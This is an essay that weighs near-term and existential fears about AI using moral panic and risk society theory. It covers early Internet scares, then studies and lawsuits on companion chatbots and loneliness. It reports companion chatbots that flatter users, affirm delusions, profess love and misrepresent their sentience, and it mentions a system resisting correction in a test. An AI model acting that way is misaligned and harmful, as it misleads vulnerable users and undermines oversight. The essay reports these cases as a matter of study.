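# Near-term AI scares and existential AI worries: one fear or several?

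## Moral panic, risk society and six questions to ask of any scare

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) covers harms that have little in common. A parent whose teenage son spends his evenings confiding in a companion chatbot, a program built to talk like a friend or partner, fears that he is losing interest in other people. A computer scientist fears that an AI system will act against its operators' intentions and that nobody will be able to correct it or switch it off. The parent's fear is about a product already on sale that affects one household at a time, while the scientist's is mostly about what later machines might do and, in its strongest form, includes harm to everyone alive.

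Either fear is easy to call a "panic", and Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observed that dismissing a reaction as a moral panic has become a familiar move in arguments about social problems. The term had a narrower meaning when it began in sociology, and sociologists use the vocabulary of the "risk society" to discuss lasting worry about hazards such as radiation. Whether "moral panic" can be used to assess fears of both chatbots and runaway AI systems depends on what the term measures.

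### Moral panic

A moral panic is a burst of public alarm, out of proportion to the harm done, about a person, group or practice that people see as a threat to society's values. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its meaning in 1972. His *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* examined the British reaction to two youth groups, the scooter-riding Mods and the motorcycling Rockers.

The episode began in Clacton, a small resort on the English east coast, over the wet Easter bank holiday weekend of 1964. Young people crowded into the town on the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years. They were bored, and rumours went round that cafés were refusing to serve them. Some scuffled and threw stones, others broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. On the Monday every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report. The *Daily Telegraph* headline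 was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups".

Cohen checked the coverage against court records, local reporting and witnesses. Police had arrested 97 people at Clacton and charged 24, about a tenth of them with offences involving violence. One charge was for obtaining sevenpence of credit by fraud for an ice-cream. The local authority put the damage at £513. At Margate that Whitsun, where the *Daily Express* described a seaside smeared with "blood and violence", the recorded violence came to little more than two stabbings and a man dropped on to a flower bed. Fifty deckchairs were broken there, not many more than on an ordinary bank holiday weekend. There was some real violence, but Cohen's complaint was that the papers had exaggerated events like these into towns under siege.

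Cohen drew a general sequence from this material. A condition, an episode or a group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians come out against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses. The authorities find some way of coping, and the supposed threat then drops out of sight or gets worse. Blame falls on a type of person, the "folk devil". Much of the panic's energy comes from moral entrepreneurs, the people and organisations that campaign to have something treated as a moral threat.

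Cohen also thought the reaction could feed the behaviour. Publicity and heavy policing push outcasts together and confirm them in their role, which brings more publicity. At Clacton, the rivalry between Londoners and local youths mattered more than the one between Mods and Rockers, which later hardened partly because newspapers wrote about it. But in the introduction to the third edition, thirty years on, Cohen called the link between panics and folk devils the weakest in the book.

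Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a book whose first edition came out in 1994, offer something closer to a checklist. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out their five criteria:

- **Concern.** Worry about the conduct of some group rises above its usual level. Opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying are the usual evidence.
- **Hostility.** The worry has an enemy, whom people regard as a danger to respectable society.
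- **Consensus.** Society as a whole, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportion.** There is a gap between the alarm about a harm and the best evidence of its size. The whole concept rests on this one.
- **Volatility.** The panic rises suddenly and fades quickly.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda reserve the term "moral panic" for cases in which someone is accused of wrongdoing, so an exaggerated fear is not enough. For example, many people worry more about dying in a plane than in a car, although cars kill far more passengers per mile. They misjudge the risk, but they aren't accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

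Garland finds the checklist useful but thinks it omits two things central to Cohen's study. One is moral soul-searching, in which people ask what has gone wrong with their society. The other is the conviction that the deviance is a symptom of something larger, which Garland sums up as "It's not just this". In his example, from February 2007, the opposition politician Alan Duncan responded to a run of fatal shootings in London by saying that Britain needed to be "recivilized". Duncan listed national failings that included binge drinking, asthma, premature babies and poor language skills. Tony Blair, then prime minister, insisted that the killings were not a metaphor for the state of the country. Garland thinks that looking beyond the immediate problem, as Duncan did, reveals the real disturbance, a fear that a cherished way of life is in danger.

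All of these features describe the reaction. They do not prove that the danger is unreal, as Cohen says at the start of the third edition. Calling a reaction a moral panic means claiming that it is exaggerated, either against better evidence about the thing itself or by comparison with more serious problems. Goode and Ben-Yehuda give the example of methamphetamine, a harmful drug about which journalists made inflated claims of "instant addiction".

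Child abuse is a harder case. Garland describes the British scare of the early 1990s over satanic ritual abuse as entirely delusional, though people went to prison because of it. But neglect and violence against children were real, and he thinks they would have led to efforts at control even without an outcry. Alarm about one subject can involve both a fantasy and a real problem, which is one reason why calling it a "panic" isn't enough to dismiss it.

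The label also comes from outsiders, who have their own sympathies. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading scholars of moral panic declined to apply the term to the American reaction, although they granted that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland suspects that they found the description "analytically appropriate but ethically taboo". Sympathies may also influence how people sort fears about AI into panics and serious worries.

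### Risk society

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, and an English translation followed in 1992. He used the term for a society preoccupied with hazards that its own industry and science produce, such as radiation, air pollution and contaminated food. Jackson and Everts (2010) quote his description of these hazards as "stowaways of normal consumption", which travel on wind and water into places people thought they had secured.

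Such a hazard can arise without anyone misbehaving. A chemical works that keeps to its permits can still poison a river, so responsibility lies with ordinary, lawful operation and with the institutions that approved it. Lay people usually cannot see or taste the danger, so they depend on instruments and on experts, who disagree. Cohen writes that when one assessment finds a drug such as Prozac safe and another finds it dangerous, the argument tends to move from the drug to the methods of assessment, and then to the honesty of the people making the claims.

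Beck also argued that insurance and compensation, the usual remedies for loss, are inadequate for these hazards. Insurance works when somebody can estimate the odds and cap the damage, and compensation works when a victim can show who caused the injury. Neither works for a nuclear accident, because its effects have no clear limit in space or time, the cause of a cancer that appears twenty years later can't be readily identified, and some of the victims may not yet be born.

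Beck's further claim, that such hazards have changed how society distributes advantage and harm, is more doubtful. Cavanagh (2007), in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, summarises Beck's view that risk falls on everyone, with new class divisions forming around the ability to avoid it. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* disputes that western society has made any such change. Beck's description of the hazards themselves matters more here, and it does not depend on how this dispute is settled.

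### Ungar's contrast and Hier's reply

In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar contrasted moral panics with the scares of a risk society. People blame a folk devil in a moral panic, but in a risk society scare, as Cavanagh reports the argument, they pass blame from one institution to the next until it settles on the routine practices of faceless corporate bodies. Ungar called this "roulette dynamics". Panics tend to start with powerful groups acting as moral entrepreneurs, whereas risk alarms tend to come from the grassroots and often accuse the powerful, as happened over nuclear power. An analyst of a panic can also compare the alarm with the evidence to judge whether it is proportionate. Ungar thought this comparison fails for risks because they lie in the future and expert claims about them conflict without resolution, so nobody can show that the alarm is exaggerated.

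On Cavanagh's account, Sean Hier, another sociologist, replied in 2003 that the two kinds of anxiety were converging in a "moralisation of risk". Critcher adds that Hier expected the risk society to generate more moral panics, whereas Ungar had expected newer anxieties to supplant them. AIDS supports Hier because, as Cohen notes, people attributed it from the outset to the moral failings of gay men and other groups, even though it has an organic cause. By contrast, Cohen thought that mad cow disease stayed too technical to count as a *moral* panic. Garland observes that reactions to risk typically begin with dangers to health and often end by questioning the morality of how people live. Cavanagh, who tried Ungar's scheme on British fears about the early Internet, found both patterns in the same scare.

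Hier has the stronger argument about blame. On proportion, Ungar found a real difficulty but concluded too much from it, because much about a future hazard can be partly checked. A reactor that has never melted down still has a record of valve failures and near misses. If nobody could ever show that an alarm about the future was exaggerated, calling something a risk would shield it from criticism, and a crank's prediction would count as much as an engineer's.

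### The six questions

Critcher defends the moral panic model as an ideal type, a starting point for analysis rather than the whole of it. Ungar's contrast between moral panic and risk society is also best used as a starting point, because each side combines several features that need not occur together. Six questions help to separate these features.

| Question | Typical answer in a moral panic | Typical answer in a risk society worry |
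|---|---|---|
| What harm do people fear, and to whom? | Damage to a society's values, often involving the young | Damage to the health or survival of a whole population |
| Who gets the blame? | A folk devil | Companies, regulators and experts by turns (circulating blame) |
| Who raises the alarm? | Officials, editors and other moral entrepreneurs | Grassroots movements and rival interest groups |
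| Can anyone check the claim against present harm? | Yes, with ordinary records and counts | Only in part, since the main harm is hidden or still to come |
| Does the alarm match the measured harm? | No, it exceeds it | Nobody can settle the matter |
| Does the concern fade or last? | It fades, though it may return | It lasts |

Each of these questions is harder to answer than the table makes it look. For example, a complaint about harm can contain both what Garland calls "anxious disapproval" of a moral threat and "fearful uncertainty" about a material hazard. Someone who worries about a teenager's use of a chatbot may fear that the teenager will come to physical harm, or may feel that a young person who prefers a machine to friends is living badly. Hospital records can provide evidence about physical harm, but little about whether the friendship is a good one.

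Who gets blamed depends partly on who has power. Cohen discusses the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a group of white youths stabbed at a London bus stop in 1993. A judicial inquiry later condemned the police for institutional racism. Cohen thought the case had most of the ingredients of a moral panic, but that the police were "just unsuitable as folk devils" because they could deny or play down the charge and had friends in the press. A large technology company has similar resources. When firms and regulators pass blame among themselves, the reason may be the nature of the hazard, or the accused may be powerful enough to deflect it.

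The source of the alarm is probably the least useful of the six questions for telling moral panics from risk society concerns. Garland thinks the reaction at Clacton itself was spontaneous and local. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, in Critcher's summary, attribute the most effective panics to grassroots feeling combined with middle-class agitation and give elites only a marginal part. If the textbook moral panic did not start with elites, an alarm from below cannot by itself show that something is a risk society concern.

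The alarm needs measuring as well as the harm. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports Ungar's complaint that researchers infer public concern from press coverage and new laws, both of which come from people several steps removed from the public. A hundred articles about a danger may reflect public fear or editors' belief that the public should be afraid.

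Some critics want to abandon the concept of moral panic because they think disproportion can't be measured. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, answers them with the example of the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug more dangerous than the Vietnam war. A year later the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the careful refutation that followed in 1971 received far less attention. Alcohol, which does irreparable harm to unborn children, caused no comparable outrage in those years. Goode also points out that the critics contradict themselves when they say both that alarm and threat can't be measured against each other and that the alarm about LSD was a rational response to the threat.

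The argument works for LSD because there were users to examine and a familiar drug to compare it with. It does not show that every harm is measurable, and some of the clues Goode recommends are weak. One is hyperbolic vocabulary, such as "epidemic" and "plague", but people use those words about real epidemics too. A small toll afterwards is also weak evidence that a fear was exaggerated. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. Only minor, scattered problems occurred. The alarm may have been excessive, but programmers had also spent years repairing the code, which may be why so little went wrong.

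Whether a claim is true and whether the alarm about it is proportionate are separate questions. Human extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to record it, so there is no observed rate to compare with the level of alarm. Whether the alarm is proportionate is therefore unknown, which supports neither the people who raise it nor those who call it hysterical. Narrower claims that feed into the fear, such as that a given system resisted correction in a test, can still be checked today.

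A string of short panics can look like one lasting worry. Cohen regards a "permanent moral panic" as a contradiction in terms, because a panic burns itself out, but he also remarks that panics about drugs have followed much the same script for about a century, with a new substance added each time. Laws can also outlast the panic that prompted them. The Mods and Rockers left the front pages, but Critcher records that Parliament passed legislation on criminal damage in direct response to them. Duration is therefore better judged by whether attention subsides between incidents than by whether laws remain in force.

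### The sorting claim

Ungar's contrast suggests a simple way to sort fears about AI. Near-term scares, which concern harm from products already in use, would count as moral panics. They include scares over companion chatbots, cheating with AI in schools, and deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, recordings or videos of real people. Existential worries, which are fears that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, would fall under risk society.

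Sorting the fears this way has an obvious appeal. Cheating has a clear culprit, and adults have long complained about the young. Well-funded companies and laboratories build advanced AI, lay people cannot inspect its workings, and experts disagree about its dangers, much as they did about the nuclear reactors Beck wrote about. Sorting is also better than merging, which means treating every fear about AI as one thing and judging them all the same way.

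This is still only a claim, but we can use the six questions to test it. The claim would be weaker if alarm about deepfakes tracked a harm that investigators can count, or if people angry about chatbots blamed the companies and never settled on a type of user. An alarm about extinction could also weaken the claim if people in power started it, the public blamed particular villains, and it faded within weeks.

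## Fears about the early Internet, 1995 to 2000

Fears about the early Internet are old enough that we can see how they turned out. In the late 1990s, British newspapers printed utopian predictions that the Internet would revive politics and create new communities, alongside warnings about the harm it would do. Cavanagh applied Ungar's contrast between moral panics and risk scares to this coverage and found two main fears: that pornography would spread moral pollution, and that paedophiles would reach children through chatrooms. Other fears appeared as coverage grew. Newspapers ran many stories about Internet addiction in 1998 and 1999, and they also reported fears that the Internet would break up communities and couples, and that people would use it to learn how to hot-wire cars and make bombs.

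These fears had little in common apart from the technology. Strangers approaching children and the decline of neighbourhoods call for different evidence and different remedies, but people could easily speak of all these fears as a single panic about the Internet.

### Panic and risk in the same stories

In the newspapers that Cavanagh read, the folk devil was the paedophile lurking in a chatroom, but blame also circulated among others. In August 1996 *The Observer*, in its "Campaign to Clean Up the Internet", accused two people in the Internet business of being "key links in the international paedophile chain". One was a director of a company that gave access to illegal photographs, and the other provided a service that let people supply them without detection. Four days later *The Telegraph* blamed governments, and named Holland and Sweden as countries that let such material circulate.

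Cavanagh concludes that this coverage did not treat paedophiles as the main culprits. Journalists tended to describe them as ill rather than evil, which left the blame with the companies and governments that had failed to contain the danger. A more frightening folk devil made these institutions' failure look worse, rather than drawing blame away from them. *The Observer* also blurred Ungar's contrast by making one director the face of a company's routine business.

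The source of the alarm changed over time, starting with journalists. *The Telegraph*'s earliest story of this kind, a feature headed "An electronic sink of depravity", was topical because the American politician Newt Gingrich had been praising the Internet. From 1995 to early 1997 ministers and police officers were prominent sources, as arrests for new "Internet crimes" gave reporters stories. Arrests can also increase alarm, because police who look harder find more offenders, and the higher figures frighten the public further. The sociologist Jock Young, writing about marijuana smokers in 1971, called the result a "fantasy crime wave".

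Pressure groups such as Internet Watch became more important later. In the summer of 2000 the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, campaigned to "out" paedophiles, and groups formed to demand a law requiring the police to reveal where convicted offenders lived. By then the press often portrayed the people who had first raised the alarm as deluded or incompetent. A researcher's view of the panic would have depended on the year studied, because the panic appeared to be led from above in 1996 but closer to a grassroots movement, though one with a national newspaper behind it, in 2000.

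The Church of England and children's charities spoke about morality, while programmers and Internet companies explained the technology, but each side often discussed the other's subject too. Statistics made moral stories look like risk assessments. In 2003, for example, *The Independent* reported that a fifth of children aged 9 to 16 had been in a chatroom and that a tenth had met in person somebody they first encountered online. Cavanagh calls such calculations a rhetorical strategy. They may well be, but a number that a journalist picks to frighten readers can still be correct, and Cavanagh does not check this one.

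Talk of future hazards, which Ungar associated with risk scares, was also common. Cavanagh notes that newspapers discussed the Internet mainly in terms of what it would become. A *Guardian* headline of August 1997, "Internet 'creating computer junkies'", suggested a nation of addicts that did not yet exist. People could not refute such stories from their own experience of the Internet, because the stories treated the future Internet as the "real" one. But Cohen had found predictions of worse to come in ordinary moral panics too, so talk about the future does not distinguish risk scares from moral panics.

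Cavanagh uses this evidence to argue that panic and risk are ways of framing an anxiety rather than separate kinds of anxiety. To frame a subject is to present it as a particular sort of problem. A journalist can frame Internet pornography morally, as wrongdoing by people who should be condemned, or technically, as the effect of a new machine on people who would otherwise have behaved. The *Daily Mail* ran the headline "Killed by the Internet" about a man who had strangled a woman and owned a large collection of extreme pornography. Cavanagh thinks technical framings last longer than moral ones because each remedy raises new worries, as when parents install filtering software and discover how much there is to filter.

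Cavanagh's account of the newspapers is convincing, and it means that the style of the coverage is a poor guide to the kind of fear behind it. But Cavanagh studied how journalists framed a danger to children and did not try to establish how many children were harmed. Nearly all the study's evidence about blame and about who raised the alarm comes from the scare over paedophiles and abuse images, and several of its press examples date from after 2000. Fears about addiction and broken communities get much less attention, so they may not have involved the same mixture of panic and risk.

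### Strangers, pornography and harassment

The best figures on strangers and pornography are American, so they only indirectly test what British newspapers feared. *Trends in Youth Internet Victimization* (Jones, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2012) compared three national telephone surveys. In each, interviewers asked a new sample of about 1,500 Internet users aged 10 to 17 the same questions about the previous year.

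| Experience in the past year | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual solicitation | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Aggressive solicitation (the solicitor made or attempted contact offline) | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Unwanted exposure to pornography | 25% | 34% | 23% |
| Online harassment | 6% | 9% | 11% |

The 19% in the first row became the well-known "1 in 5" figure, which *Declines in 2 online risks for youth* (Collier, 2011) describes as widely misrepresented. The questions covered any unwanted sexual talk or request for sexual information, and young people who knew the solicitor's age mostly believed it was another young person, so the figure is not a count of adult predators, though it is easy to mistake for one.

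The fall to 9% is encouraging but is weak evidence about predators. Aggressive solicitations, which most resemble the newspaper stories about strangers, hardly changed. Jones and colleagues also warn that adults who succeed in abusing children they meet online usually approach them in ways the children find flattering, which questions about unwanted messages don't capture. The researchers therefore also counted anyone who reported an online sexual relationship with an adult. There were none in 2000, eight in 2005 and one in 2010, too few to show a trend.

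Still, the surveys give good reason to think that the popular fear of online predators was exaggerated. That fear was widespread in Britain, where Burn and Willet (2004) found that 70% of the 11- to 12-year-olds and 14- to 15-year-olds in an Internet safety programme named paedophilia as a risk, although the programme played it down.

Exaggerated alarm may have done some good. Jones and colleagues suggest that solicitations fell partly because young people moved from chatrooms to social networks, where they mostly talked to people they knew, but they also mention safety lessons and well-publicised prosecutions. If those helped, the alarm contributed to the decline, and the low figure for 2010, like the quiet start to the year 2000, does not show that the warnings were needless.

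In surveys, young people's unwanted exposure to pornography rose until 2005 and then fell, which Jones and colleagues attribute to better filters and warier users. This only partly answers the original fear, because the fall was in pictures that young people came across by accident. The share who looked at pornography on purpose stayed fairly stable, which would still worry someone who thinks that pornography corrupts the young.

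Harassment was the only one of these problems to rise in both periods, and it is missing from Cavanagh's list of fears. It reached 15% among girls in 2010. According to Jones and colleagues, public concern about "cyberbullying" had risen sharply only recently. Some of the increase may be ordinary bullying that moved online, since other surveys found that bullying as a whole was declining. Even so, online harassment, which often came from classmates, grew during years when newspapers were writing about the dangers of strangers.

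### Images of child abuse

The fear about abuse images has a very different record. In 1990 the Home Office estimated that about 7,000 such images were circulating in Britain, on paper and video. *Online Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a briefing from the British think tank Demos, contrasts this with recent police seizures, which often involve millions of images.

In March 1998 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit clearinghouse, opened the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from Internet companies. NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024) gives 4,560 reports for 1998 in its yearly totals, but 2,772 in its text. The yearly totals rose to 19,245 in 2000, 223,374 in 2010 and 36.2 million in 2023. More than 99% of the 2023 reports concerned abuse images and videos.

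Much of this growth reflects better detection, since scanning software finds material that nobody would have reported in 1998. Bursztein, Bright and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet*, found that reports from companies first outnumbered those from the public in July 2009. This coincided with the release of Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which recognises known images even when they have been slightly altered.

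Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, raises further doubts about the totals. Companies report the same pictures repeatedly, and the reports include images that people shared in disgust or as a joke, as well as some that teenagers took of themselves. Grimm rejects talk of an "explosion" because reports have grown at a roughly steady rate since 2014, by about 3.9 million a year. Grimm attributes this growth mainly to more people having social media accounts.

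Grimm's figures suggest that growth in the number of accounts explains only part of the rise in reports. Reports per 1,000 accounts rose from about one to almost eight over the decade, while total reports rose about 33-fold between 2014 and 2023. If the rate per account rose eightfold, growth in accounts explains only a fourfold increase. Better detection may account for much of the higher rate, but Grimm leaves the cause open.

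Recent totals are no easier to interpret. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 21.3 million reports for 2025, well below the 2023 figure, but the drop doesn't show that abuse has declined. NCMEC had already warned that end-to-end encryption could eliminate up to 80% of reports by preventing companies from reading their users' messages.

British figures avoid one of these problems because analysts check the reports they receive. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which Cavanagh lists among the pressure groups as "Internet Watch", assesses reports and gets illegal material removed. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records that it assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed child sexual abuse material in 311,610 of them. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 291,730 and describes 2025 as the worst year in the IWF's thirty-year history, with AI-generated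 videos adding to the problem.

Anyone who dismissed the fear as overblown in 2000 because the CyberTipline received only about fifty reports a day would have badly misjudged what was coming. Nobody can say exactly how much of the growth in reports since 1998 is new abuse and how much is better detection.

The fear of strangers has not ended either. NCMEC defines "online enticement" as communicating online with someone believed to be a child, with the intent to commit a sexual offence or abduction. Reports rose from 44,155 in 2021 to 186,819 in 2023 and reached 1.4 million in 2025. A 2024 law requiring companies to report enticement explains part of the increase after 2023, but not the earlier rise.

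Some of these cases involve financial sextortion, in which an offender persuades a child, often a teenage boy, to send a sexual image and then demands money. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after becoming victims. The reassuring survey results of 2010 applied to the Internet at that time and could not show what offenders would do later.

Some of the other fears have no such record. The fear that the Internet would spread criminal know-how merged into later worries about terrorism. Internet addiction and the decline of community are harder to measure, because researchers would first have to agree on how much use is too much and what makes a community healthy.

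### Lessons for fears about AI

Any single verdict on "the Internet panic" in 2000 would have been wrong, because the panic combined several different fears. Dismissing them all would have meant ignoring abuse images, but anyone who accepted them all would have believed that the typical child was under constant threat from predators. Neither verdict would have drawn attention to harassment. Fears about AI products are also grouped together, and much of the talk about AI concerns what it will become. Companion chatbots, deepfakes and cheating therefore each need their own evidence, and someone has to keep collecting it as the technology and its users change.

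The early Internet is a much less useful comparison for fears about loss of control or extinction. Each fear on Cavanagh's list concerned harm that would leave most people alive and able to respond. Researchers could count the early cases, companies could improve their filters, and legislators could amend flawed laws. Nobody could do this after an extinction, so the outcomes of the Internet fears are not evidence either way about that risk.

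## Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a user's friend or partner. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and much of its personality comes from instructions that the company adds before the user types anything. For one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues turned an ordinary OpenAI model into a companion by adding a few sentences, which told it that it was "Jessie" and was creative, very talkative and able to chat for hours. For a version that posed as a human, they also gave the model the last 40 messages, so that Jessie would stay consistent about details it had already mentioned, such as having a dog.

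Replika offers a single continuing friend or partner, while Character.AI lets users choose from fictional characters, mentors and lovers or invent their own. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) put the combined users of such services in the hundreds of millions. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can also serve as a companion, even though it isn't sold as one, and much of the recent litigation concerns ChatGPT.

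Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend on what counts as use. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried one at least once. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support.

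### How the alarm grew

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

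The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI*. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents alleged that it had discouraged him from turning to his family and had helped him plan his suicide. They quoted his chat logs at length and alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

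Regulators and companies then moved quickly. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. In October California enacted SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also tell users they know are minors to take a break and remind them that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, thirteen months after Garcia sued.

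By late 2026 the main target was OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June, and eight other state attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The eight states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical.

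Private suits have also multiplied, and a coordinated proceeding in California now includes many of them. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more that October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News's *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI went bankrupt that October, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble earning revenue.

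### Loneliness and dependence

The lawsuits concern a few terrible cases, but most of the research is about how lonely ordinary users feel. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion can briefly relieve loneliness. In April 2023 they asked people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion or a stranger, watching YouTube, or doing nothing.

| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
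|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (no clear change) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

In a further experiment, people who talked to a companion every day for a week kept getting relief from the conversations. The experiments found real effects, but the groups in the 15-minute study were small, and it compared the companion with a stranger in a text chat, who is much easier to match than a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

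*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. At the start and end, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use, and emotional dependence, meaning how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how upset they were without it.

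On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Random assignment does allow comparisons between kinds of use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics of their choice, but also less dependent on the chatbot, which most people who worry about companion chatbots would not expect.

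The trial's most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less social with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier by the fourth, without one causing the other. The participants were also about 40 years old on average, 71.5% of them had never used a companion chatbot, and they averaged just over five minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about a 14-year-old who spends whole evenings on Character.AI.

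More recently, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty such assistants. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

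Because the researchers decided who gave up AI, this is good evidence of causation. But it is not evidence about companionship, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact even if it isn't presented as a friend. If so, rules aimed at companion products would miss part of the effect.

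The findings conflict less than they appear to, because a conversation with a chatbot could relieve loneliness this evening and also replace the phone call that would have prevented it next week. A proper test would randomly assign people to have or not have a companion chatbot for a year, and nobody has run one. The long studies of companionship have instead followed people who chose for themselves whether to use one.

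In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, using chatbots more for company predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution, and their result depends heavily on the measure.

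Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The researchers think that chatbots displace human contact. But these measures of chatbot use, human contact and well-being all came from the second survey, so losing touch with friends could equally have come before the heavier chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out by then, and their later well-being is unknown.

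The Stanford HAI article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes related research from the same laboratory, which found lower well-being among people with few social ties who turned to companions for emotional support. These people have the most to gain from a companion that works as advertised, but they are also the most likely to be unhappy already.

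The broadest evidence on young people is a Gallup survey from November 2026, which covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

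### Delusions and suicide

Averages like these reveal little about the harms in the lawsuits. One is the "delusional spiral", a long exchange in which a chatbot keeps affirming a user's false belief and the user grows more convinced of it. The user often believes that the chatbot is conscious, or that they have unlocked a superintelligent ability in it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who said chatbots had harmed them. In every case the chatbot had professed romantic love or close friendship, and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Psychologists plausibly suggest that when someone becomes attached to a strange idea, uncritical agreement can harden it into a delusion. Friends and relatives usually express doubt, but chatbots tend to agree and flatter, partly because developers train them on users' approval.

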